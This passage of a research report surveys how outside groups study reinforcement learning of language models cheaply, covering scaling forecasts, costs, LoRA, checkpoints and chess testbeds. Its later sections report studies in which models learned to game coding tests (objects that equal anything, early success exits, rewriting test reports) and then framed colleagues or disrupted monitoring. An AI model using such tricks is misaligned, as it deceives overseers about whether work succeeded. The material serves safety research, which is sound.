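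Finally, the forecasts hold for stable recipes. An unstable recipe can follow its predicted curve until it collapses, and a group that stops training halfway would not see the collapse.

The study's results may be its most useful contribution to outsiders. A university can adopt the larger batches, the 32-bit layer and the rest of ScaleRL without repeating the 400,000 GPU-hours that went into choosing them. But those choices may not suit its model and tasks.

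### Do the forecasts hold elsewhere?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley tested how well two kinds of curve predict performance on tasks beyond the training data. They trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted both Khatri's curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable, and nothing in the data showed which would hold later. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as Khatri's curve predicts.

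Forecasts were reliable for mathematics up to the limit tested, but much less reliable for coding and planning, and individual benchmarks were harder to predict than their average. Earlier studies had checked their forecasts only on problems like those used in training. Khatri and colleagues report gains on outside tests, but found that runs with small batches stopped improving on those tests while scores on problems held out from the training data kept rising.

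As Wolfe explains, Khatri's curve predicts the rest of a run from its beginning, but the one from Tan and colleagues can also predict a large model's performance from smaller models. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters to forecast the performance of the 72-billion-parameter model. This kind of forecast would be far more valuable to outsiders, since they might not have to train the large model. So far the evidence covers only one family of models, one algorithm and mathematics problems.

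Forecasts have covered larger increases in compute outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two computer games with automatically generated levels, at up to a hundred times the compute used for the fit. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results, were much easier to predict than raw scores. A better measure might improve forecasts for language models too, though nobody has shown a comparable range for them.

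### The IsoCompute Playbook

The largest study led by universities asks a more practical question. Given a fixed number of rollouts, how should a group divide them? Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, describe the budget as

C = Bp × n × M

where Bp is the number of problems in each step, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of steps. With a million rollouts and 32 problems per step, a group could use 8 rollouts per problem and take about 3,900 steps, or use 128 and take about 240.

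The team, from UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and the university MBZUAI, used about 120,000 H200-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. That would cost $240,000 at $2 per GPU-hour and occupy a 1,100-GPU cluster for less than five days. The team varied n from 8 to 2,048 and trained models separately on easy problems, which the main model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and hard ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time.

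The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then stopped rising. Small groups of rollouts gave fast early gains but levelled off sooner, so this is another setting where the best choice in a short experiment is the wrong one for a long run. On easy problems, 512 rollouts eventually did best, and increasing to 2,048 didn't help. On hard problems, the best number was lower because large groups used too much compute on problems the model never solved.

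Sampling more rollouts per problem helps partly because an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Even in the easy set, some problems ended training with a pass rate near zero. Progress was more uniform across problems when each had more rollouts. The number of problems per step mattered less. On the easy set, varying it changed the score by about 2%, compared with 9% for varying the rollouts per problem.

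This seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues' finding that the split between problems and rollouts hardly mattered, but they compared only 8 to 32 rollouts per problem, with a total of 768 rollouts per step. A group that read only one of the two studies could easily overestimate how widely that study's advice applies.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues report several limits to their recipe. When they fixed the total number of rollouts per step, the best split between problems and rollouts per problem went up and down with the length of training on hard problems, with no clear trend. The best number of rollouts also depended on the model and the amount of data. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, 512 rollouts led to overfitting and 256 worked better. They did not test steps with very large numbers of both problems and rollouts, which a frontier company might well use.

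They also had to find stable settings before they could measure any trend. Two penalties, one for drifting from the original model and one for becoming too predictable, kept training stable on easy problems but destabilised it on hard ones. A university can use their rules to decide how to spend a budget once it has a working set-up, but it still has to pay for a series of small runs to find its own numbers.

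### How much do identical runs differ?

Two runs with the same settings give different results because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating a run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random choices. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 either way, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise. Each run took about 16,000 GPU-hours, so measuring the noise took more compute than many groups have for a whole project.

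Other studies found similar variation in test scores:

| Study | Runs compared | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 3 near-repeats, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 seeds, 7 billion parameters | about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 seeds, 32 billion parameters | up to about 0.5 points |

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) attributes most of the variation on individual benchmarks to the small number of test questions, a problem that more testing can fix with little compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the larger model's scores varied less. If this holds generally, outside researchers need to repeat their experiments more often than companies do, because they work with smaller models.

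Behaviour can vary far more from seed to seed than scores do. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with one of two rewards and measured how strongly their actions depended on their written reasoning. Three seeds trained with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three trained with a reward for faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. A researcher with one run per reward could have found a large benefit from the second reward or a small disadvantage, depending on the seeds.

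The number of repeats a comparison needs grows quickly with the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

runs per version ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)²

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on runs with one or a few GPUs, gives matching figures. If the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 2-point gain would take only about four.

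By this formula, the earlier example, with three runs for each of two rewards, could detect a difference of about 2.3 standard deviations. In practice the difference would have to be somewhat larger, because three runs give a poor estimate of the noise. That is adequate for test scores with a standard deviation of one point, but for a behaviour with a standard deviation of 5 points, the comparison would miss most differences below 11 or 12 points. Using 16 runs per reward would take about 598,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million, at the rate of the thousand-step Qwen3-235B run.

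### Scores are easier to forecast than behaviour

These curves all predict how often a verifier will accept the model's answers, but for safety research, why it accepts them can matter more. If a forecast of 0.60 on a set of coding tasks proves correct, the model may have solved 60% of the tasks properly, or it may have solved 50% and passed another 10% by exploiting weak tests. The curve would look the same in both cases. Khatri and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using mathematics problems with checkable answers, so their results provide very little evidence about reward hacking.

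Soubki and colleagues show in a simulation of a toy model trained with GRPO that the reward function alone doesn't determine what happens to other traits. They kept the reward function the same but varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers, and the trait's frequency changed differently in each case. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward.

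Short runs can therefore miss rare behaviour. If a model tries some trick in one of every ten million rollouts, a run of two million rollouts, roughly the size of Khatri's early comparisons, has about an 18% chance of containing it at least once. The company Reflection generated over 100 million rollouts for its Beam model, enough for about ten examples at the same rate. RL could then start to reinforce the trick, which usually would not have appeared in the shorter run.

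Beam's training also went far beyond the range of any published forecast. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it ran on 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks, and the team saw no sign of a plateau. That is up to 7 million GPU-hours, or 70 times Khatri's longest run. This is consistent with Khatri's curve, which assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A company can keep adding tasks, and each addition may change the curve's ceiling.

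## How do researchers study reinforcement learning on a small budget?

Researchers who can't pay for a run of Beam's size, or even for one of Khatri's early comparisons, can shrink the model, train fewer of its weights, analyse a run that someone else paid for, or replace language with a simpler environment. Some skip RL and directly train a model to show the behaviour they want to study.

### Small open models on one server

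Ordinary RL is affordable if the model is small and its answers are short. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models to predict real events. The main experiment used 512 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with a short news summary. The model gave a probability, and its reward was higher the closer that probability was to the market price. It made 16 attempts at each question in a single pass through the set.

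Runs with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters took two to three hours on a single H100, or about $4 to $6 at $2 per GPU-hour. A 14-billion-parameter model that could search old versions of Wikipedia took 12 hours on four H100s, or $96. The main runs were cheap because the model generated very little text. They had 8,192 rollouts of at most 1,024 tokens, for a maximum of 8.4 million tokens. A single step of the Qwen3-235B run could produce twice as many.

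Memory is still a limit, because ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80. Levy trained all the weights, so the run must have stored some values at lower precision or outside the GPU's memory. Keeping everything in 16 bits, for example, would need about 56 gigabytes.

Models of all three sizes in the main experiment ended with better average scores than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received the same summaries. But the best and the worst of the six runs both used the 7-billion-parameter model, so two runs per size are too few to show whether size matters. Levy thinks the short summaries limited all the models. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models, so the small models' advantage may depend on the summaries being short.

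Cheap runs also let researchers find out how much luck matters. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. One training version rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for getting close to that number. A second randomly replaced the number with 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise, to imitate a forecaster who learns only whether an event happened. A third rewarded only the right format.

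In one early run, learning from random outcomes worked almost as well as learning from the true probabilities. In another, it was hardly better than rewarding only the format. Levy then repeated the experiment with more seeds. Random outcomes gave an average accuracy of about 0.65, slightly worse than the 0.675 from rewarding only the format, which provides no useful feedback. The true probabilities gave 0.75.

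A low-cost experiment can still use a poor method. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because later work found that omitting this step gives better-calibrated probabilities when outcomes are random. Khatri and colleagues had found that it made little difference on mathematics problems, where correctness isn't random. The division may therefore have weakened Levy's results on learning from outcomes, including an experiment in which the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

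The small scale also leaves out many of the behaviors that worry safety researchers. A model that writes at most 1,024 tokens about a news summary has no test suite to tamper with and little room for a long plan.

### Training only a few weights

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lets researchers work with larger models by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. For each matrix of weights W, the model uses

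W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here A and B are two thin matrices, r is their rank (the number of rows in A and columns in B), and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ordinary training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 or 262,144 at rank 32. The full set of added matrices is called an adapter.

Training a small LoRA adapter can be enough because RL gives the model little information to store. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit per rollout, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out. In one of the company's experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each provided at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 3 million trainable numbers. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's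 results.

The true amount is usually less than one bit per rollout. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, each verdict carries only about 0.29 bits, because failure is so predictable. But a judge that scores ten criteria separately can provide more than one bit. The argument shows only that an adapter has room for the information. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can find the right values.

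LoRA has done well in tests so far. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems with LoRA and with ordinary training, trying a range of learning rates for each. Even at rank 1, LoRA reached the same peak score as ordinary training. The company then trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, with rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves were nearly identical at every rank, and the model learned to backtrack and check its own work with both methods.

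A poor choice of learning rate or adapter placement could easily spoil a comparison between LoRA and ordinary training. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for ordinary training, and adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other large layers. A researcher who copied the settings of an ordinary training run might wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

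Thinking Machines sells a training service that uses LoRA, so outside tests are valuable. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA could match full training in RL with little data. *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*, from the newsletter The Kaitchup, was more cautious, noting that the rank-1 result seemed to hold only partially for a small model in a replication by the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* still recommends smaller ranks for RL than for other training.

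The most extreme result comes from *TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta. With only 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Such a small change probably steers the model towards abilities it already has. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its first tests because their pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds.

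LoRA may also have a weakness in long runs. In supervised tests, where the model learned from worked examples, large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt ordinary training, and raising the rank didn't help. If the same is true of RL, LoRA would do worst with the large batches that raised the performance ceiling in Khatri's experiments.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Ordinary training of Qwen3-235B needs about 3.8 terabytes, but with LoRA the fixed weights take up 470 gigabytes in 16-bit form and the adapter adds little. One server with eight H200s could therefore both generate rollouts and train on them. Generating all the text would still be slow. For the thousand-step run described earlier, generation alone would take about 73 days on eight chips.

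The tests mostly compare scores, plus a few visible reasoning habits. They don't show whether a LoRA run learns reward hacking at the same step as a full run, or as strongly. An adapter might weaken some side effects, and comparing the two methods in an environment with a known flaw would be a cheap way to find out.

### Hosted training and its price

Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, keeps one copy of a model in memory and runs many customers' adapters on it. The customer writes the training loop and supplies the prompts and verifier, and the company manages the chips. A university can therefore train a model too large to load on its own hardware.

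Tinker charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the rates for each model after an increase on 17 July 2026. The next table applies these rates to a run of 1,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step, assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per rollout. The run totals 2.56 billion tokens, and the customer pays both to generate them and to train on them. The last column shows how many complete runs $50,000 would buy.

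| Model | Generation, per million tokens | Training, per million tokens | Cost of the run | Runs for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.60 | $0.44 | $2,700 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | $1.34 | $1.18 | $6,400 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | $4.22 | $3.72 | $20,300 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $7.50 | $6.60 | $36,100 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, the same number as R1-Zero. At these rates, 5.3 million rollouts of 5,000 tokens would cost about $211,000, close to DeepSeek's $202,000 for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's rollouts may well have been longer on average, which would raise the estimate. The service removes the need to assemble and manage 512 chips, but a large run is still expensive.

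With small models, researchers can realistically do the repeated runs recommended in earlier sections. Comparing two rewards with three seeds each would cost about $16,000 with Qwen3-8B. A noisy behaviour might require 16 seeds per reward, which would cost $85,000.

Long tasks with tools are a worse fit because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists $4.05 per million generated tokens for its own model, Inkling, and $0.17 per million for rereading text that is still in the cache. Rereading a million tokens of conversation about 125 times, as in Microsoft's median software engineering task, would cost about $21, five times as much as generating them.

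Renting chips can be cheaper for a group that keeps them busy. For supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter model, Huynh estimates $0.09 per million tokens on a rented A100, compared with $0.40 on Tinker before its price increase. He estimates that Tinker is the better choice if the rented chip would be in use less than 40% to 50% of the time. Huynh's employer rents out GPUs, so the comparison may favour renting, but a student who spends most of the day debugging would plausibly save money with Tinker.

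Researchers who use a hosted service also give up some control over their experiments. Tinker does not offer full training. Its operators choose the hardware and number formats, which can affect the result, as with Khatri's 32-bit layer. In June 2026, Thinking Machines retired every model the service had launched with, including Qwen3-235B. Anyone who wanted to add seeds to an earlier experiment on those models would have had to move it elsewhere.

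Grants can cover much of the cost. Thinking Machines' post *Tinker*, published in the service's first month, announced research grants starting at $5,000, along with $250 in credits per student for university courses. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* later added grants of up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models. Its suggested topics include when reward hacking emerges and whether small runs can predict it.

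Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the credits expire after 12 months and can't be used for university overheads. Researchers must also get the company's written approval before publishing work that uses its materials or mentions it, which matters for independent research. A paper on safety problems in Inkling, for example, would need approval from Thinking Machines, which made the model.

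### Runs that someone else paid for

Published checkpoints let researchers study a training run they could not afford themselves. They can give every checkpoint the same test and see when the model's behaviour changed. For example, generating 1,000 answers of 5,000 tokens from each of ten checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model would produce 50 million tokens and cost $30 at Tinker's rate for generating text with a model of that size.

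For *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints from three public projects (DeepScaleR, JustRL and Skywork-OR1) and from their own runs. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value during training and measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the weight moves in a straight line and 0 if the line explains none of its variation. In 12 RL set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87.

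The probabilities the model assigned to particular words also changed steadily. To measure this, the team generated a fixed set of solutions with the original model, then calculated the probability that each later checkpoint assigned to every word in them. The probability of "wait" rose almost in a straight line. Because the text stayed the same, longer answers could not distort the measurement. The higher length limit may have distorted DeepSeek's count of the word in R1-Zero's output.

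Wang and colleagues think the path is straight because the training signal is noisy. All the steps in a rollout share one score, so many get the wrong credit. Over many rollouts these errors mostly cancel, leaving a steady push towards the patterns that most often succeed. When the team added random errors to supervised training, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but it fell again when they added too much noise.

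The study was not especially cheap, even though it used existing checkpoints. The team reports about 28,800 H200 GPU-hours, or $57,600 at $2 per GPU-hour. Most of this went on new runs that varied the model, algorithm and settings.

Fully open releases are more useful still. Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's training data and code as well as its weights, so researchers can search the data for the origin of a behaviour. By contrast, outsiders can't check how many answers from OpenAI's models were in DeepSeek-R1's pretraining data. Researchers can also download the results of Olmo 3.1's $226,000 RL extension for free, but they still depend on Ai2's choice of tasks and rewards and on which training steps it saved.

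### What was six times faster?

If the weights move in a straight line, a researcher might be able to skip part of the training. Wang and colleagues predict the weights at a later step t from two earlier checkpoints, at steps t0 and t1:

W(t) = W(t0) + β × (W(t1) − W(t0)), where β = (t − t0) / (t1 − t0)

When the prediction was based on steps 0 and 300, the predicted model's score on AIME 2024 rose until about step 900, then fell. Small errors in the direction grow with distance, so the team alternated between training and prediction, for example by training for 20 steps, jumping ahead by 100, and then training again to correct the direction.

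The paper reports a 6.1-fold speed-up over standard RL. Ordinary training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 1,100 steps to score more than 38% on AIME 2024, while the version with jumps took 180 steps of actual training. To reach 40%, however, the best schedule needed 900 steps, a speed-up of only 1.6-fold. The two targets differ by less than one of the test's 30 questions. The saving apparently shrinks quickly as the model approaches its best score.

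The method's advantage is more modest at equal numbers of training steps, where its average score across three mathematics tests and one coding test was between one and two points higher than standard RL's. Its coding score was lower in two of the four comparisons. The team also used different schedules for different budgets, and someone with a new task would need extra runs to choose a schedule.

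This could help a group that wants a good model cheaply, but it is riskier for a group that studies model behaviour. The model generates no rollouts during a jump, so no new strategy can emerge and be reinforced. The predicted model might match the score of a fully trained one and still lack a behaviour that would have appeared late in training. The evidence covers only tasks with checkable answers.

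The weights stopped moving in a straight line around the time the model's output lost its variety, a common way for runs to fail. If the change in direction comes first, it could give safety researchers an early warning of the failure. The team doesn't yet know which comes first.

### A miniature world

Researchers who start from a large language model's checkpoints have to accept whatever its developers did in pretraining. In a simpler domain, they have enough compute to vary every stage of training. Shen and colleagues used chess. Their models write only chess moves, using four tokens per move from a vocabulary of 81. The team pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

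With a 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 H200-hours, or $320. The largest pretraining budget was 6.5 × 10^19 operations, or 50 to 120 H100-hours by the formula used earlier. At these prices the team could test 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models that predicted human games better also scored higher after RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster during RL.

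The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. These shares are based on operation counts, but RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a different split might be better for a group that pays by the GPU-hour.

Chess also helps researchers test whether RL creates an ability or brings out one the model already had. A chess position has a short list of legal moves and a puzzle has one best move, whereas the number of possible answers in ordinary language is enormous. Shen and colleagues could therefore estimate the probability of every move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move whose probability had been below 5% into the model's top three.

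On other hard puzzles, RL made the model more confident in a wrong move. These puzzles were not in the training set, so the model must have learned this misplaced confidence from other positions. This may explain why RL raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt but often did little to raise the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

The team found a similar pattern when it checked its main results with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, including some of the data Ai2 had released with Olmo 3. By the same formula, pretraining on 200 billion tokens would take roughly 1,000 to 2,200 H100-hours, so a well-funded laboratory could run even this more realistic test.

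A second study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026), used chess to examine the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter language model. Training the model to predict the best move before RL led to the strongest play, but its reasoning no longer agreed with the move it chose. When the researchers instead trained it on longer sequences of moves before RL, it played about as well and its reasoning stayed consistent with its moves. Training before RL can therefore affect whether the reasoning is trustworthy, even when the final scores are similar.

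Chess puzzles, like clean mathematics problems, are poorly suited to studying reward hacking. A model that only writes moves also can't flatter a judge or misreport its work.

### Models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers often want to know whether they could detect or remove a bad trait in a model, but waiting for RL to produce one is slow and uncertain. They can instead train a model to have the trait, usually by fine-tuning it to imitate examples they write or generate, such as answers that hide a mistake. Because they then know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a test detects it.

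Training a model to imitate examples costs very little because the model generates no rollouts during training. Huynh mentions a tutorial in which someone fine-tuned Qwen3-8B four times on 7,244 examples for about $25, including failed attempts. Training a bad trait this way should cost no more, although producing good examples may take time.

The trait can also spread further than the researchers intended. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on unrelated tasks. Thinking Machines lists this among its grant topics and asks whether it could happen by accident in ordinary fine-tuning.

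Researchers can also use imitation to set up an RL experiment on a trick that would otherwise be too rare to appear in a small run. If they first fine-tune the model to use the trick in 1% of its answers, a step with 512 rollouts will contain about five examples. They can then watch whether RL makes the trick more or less common, and how this depends on the reward.

Such an experiment can't show how often the trick would have arisen without help. A trait learned by imitation may also work differently inside the model, and be easier to find or remove, than one that developed over thousands of steps of RL. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the weights moved in a much less straight line in the supervised run than in the RL runs, which hints at such a difference. But the supervised run also used different data and a learning rate at least a hundred times higher, so the type of training may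 not be the reason.

The table compares what each approach costs, what researchers can observe with it, and what they have to accept without checking. Costs for rented chips are based on an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Approach | Example cost | What researchers can observe | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model on one server | $4 to $96 per run (Levy) | A complete run, repeated with many seeds | Larger models and longer tasks behave similarly |
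| LoRA on a hosted service | $2,700 to $36,100 for 1,000 steps on Tinker | Every rollout and score, even with very large models | An adapter picks up the same habits as full training |
| Published checkpoints | $30 for a simple test; $57,600 for Wang and colleagues' study, including new runs | Changes during a run they did not pay for | Nothing important happened between the saved steps |
| Chess | $320 for 2,000 RL steps with a 50-million-parameter model (Shen and colleagues) | Every stage of training and the probability of each move | Language models change in similar ways |
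| Bad trait taught by imitation | About $25 for a small fine-tuning run | Whether tests detect the trait and further training removes it | RL would produce a similar trait |

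## Which safety findings carry over from small runs to frontier training?

Cheap experiments on small models are informative about frontier models only if both kinds of model change in similar ways during RL. Sometimes they don't, and size isn't always the reason. In the best-known example, models of about the same size responded very differently to the same meaningless reward when trained on math problems.

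### Random rewards that seemed to work

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems for 300 steps, varying only the reward rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
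| A wrong answer that the original model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a 50% chance for every rollout) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

With random rewards, the model still made almost three quarters of the gain it made with correct rewards. The team then tried the same rules on eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math series. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every rule except the random one. Meta's Llama 3 models and Ai2's Olmo 2 models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with wrong or random rewards, and Olmo 2 made large gains only when rewarded for correct answers.

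At the time, many researchers tested new training methods mainly on Qwen. Shao and colleagues found that two published methods that needed very little correct feedback, one of which used a single training problem, also worked on Qwen but often failed on other models. A researcher who tested only on Qwen could have credited a method with an improvement that rewarding answers at random would nearly have matched.

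### Why they worked for Qwen

Shao and colleagues think RL brought out a habit the Qwen2.5-Math models had picked up in pretraining. Before any RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28% of those without. (A table in the paper gives 35% for the second figure, but only 28% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) RL with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%.

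Two further experiments support this explanation. When the team made the model begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team withheld rewards from answers that contained Python, the reward for a boxed answer stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B but started helping a version of Olmo 2 that had been writing bad code in 98% of its answers. Code doesn't fully explain the gains, because the reward for wrong answers still raised Qwen's MATH-500 score under the same restriction.

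Shao and colleagues attribute a random reward's ability to strengthen existing habits to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can usefully move a probability. Advantages in a group sum to zero, and when they are assigned at random, they favour no type of answer on average. Clipping, however, affects rare and common words differently. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because an 11% increase would already bring the probability to 1. A word with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the team removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance across runs with different seeds.

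Other researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards and attributed the unreliable results to contaminated data. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given the beginning of a benchmark question, reproduced the rest word for word and solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Shao and colleagues' own results give this view some support. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

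*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data that its researchers believe Qwen had not seen. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and does not extract useful information from the reward.

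These explanations can all be partly right, since a model can bring both remembered solutions and a habit of writing code from pretraining. *Select and Improve* (2026) found in a controlled study that RL can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and that choosing a strategy sometimes contributed more than getting better at it. Neither this nor the Qwen result shows that RL never adds anything new. Shao and colleagues limit their suggestion to the compute used in open-source training, and in the chess experiments described earlier, correct moves rose from very low probabilities.

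Safety experiments should include a run with random rewards and a second family of models. If a model becomes just as flattering under random rewards as under a reward for helpfulness, the helpfulness reward probably isn't the cause. These additions can double or triple the number of runs, which is affordable with small models but much harder with large ones.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Some of the most important safety results come from companies studying their own training. In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. This emergent misalignment followed from RL in those environments, not from imitating bad examples.

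In one version of the experiment, the prompt described several ways to cheat. In the other, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that explained the tricks. RL on coding tasks then rewarded the model whenever the tests passed, even if it had cheated. Training on the documents alone had not raised the model's overall score on six misalignment evaluations, which points to RL as the cause of the misalignment.

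To repeat this exactly, an outsider would need Claude's pre-RL weights, Anthropic's coding environments and the details of its other post-training, none of which are public. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom reported the closest version they could build at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion.

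The team left open the same three ways to cheat as Anthropic had. A model could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed". The tasks were programming competition problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, which made cheating the easier way to earn a reward. For the version with documents, the team trained each model on about 70,000 documents, or roughly 150 million tokens over two passes.

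The hacking itself reproduced well. With hints in the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most of the settings, even though the prompt told them not to. With documents and no hints, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. Greater size evidently didn't help here, since the 7-billion-parameter Olmo learned to hack and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss did not.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. The next table gives results for the Olmo runs with documents, each with two seeds. One test measures whether the model will frame a colleague, and another whether it will disrupt monitoring.

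| Model | Frames a colleague | Disrupts monitoring | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seed 1 | 65% | 4% | 19.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B, seed 2 | 39% | 10% | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, seed 1 | 25% | 9% | 9.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B, seed 2 | 15% | 15% | 8.6% |

The averages here are higher than the published ones, which range from 5.7% to 12.8%. The team dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models, but its published averages match the sum of the other four scores divided by six rather than four. With either divisor, framing a colleague accounts for most of the total in three of the four runs. No run exceeded 7.5% on the two tests that ask general questions about values and plans.

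The results are weaker still when compared with runs that had the cheats disabled. The 32-billion-parameter model was clearly more misaligned than its comparison run, but the difference was less certain for the smaller model, because RL without cheating had also made it slightly more misaligned. When the team combined documents with hints, gpt-oss-120b ended up significantly less misaligned than before. Unlike Anthropic, the team found that the documents alone raised the misalignment scores of the two larger models, so RL can't fully explain those models' later behavior.

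Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. With only three tricks to learn, a model can memorise them without learning anything general about cheating. Open models may also associate cheating with being bad less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker idea of themselves as a consistent character. A reader who tried one of the released checkpoints found some support for memorisation, because the model still cheated in all 20 samples after the reader deleted its written reasoning.

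This result isn't clearly a failure to replicate, because the model, tasks and training all differed from Anthropic's. But it does show that reward hacking doesn't reliably cause broad misalignment in every model that learns it. The institute is better equipped than most outsiders, and ran most of the training on Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol. Even so, its compute was too limited to use models above 500 billion parameters without significant effort.

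### Watching o3 side with its grader

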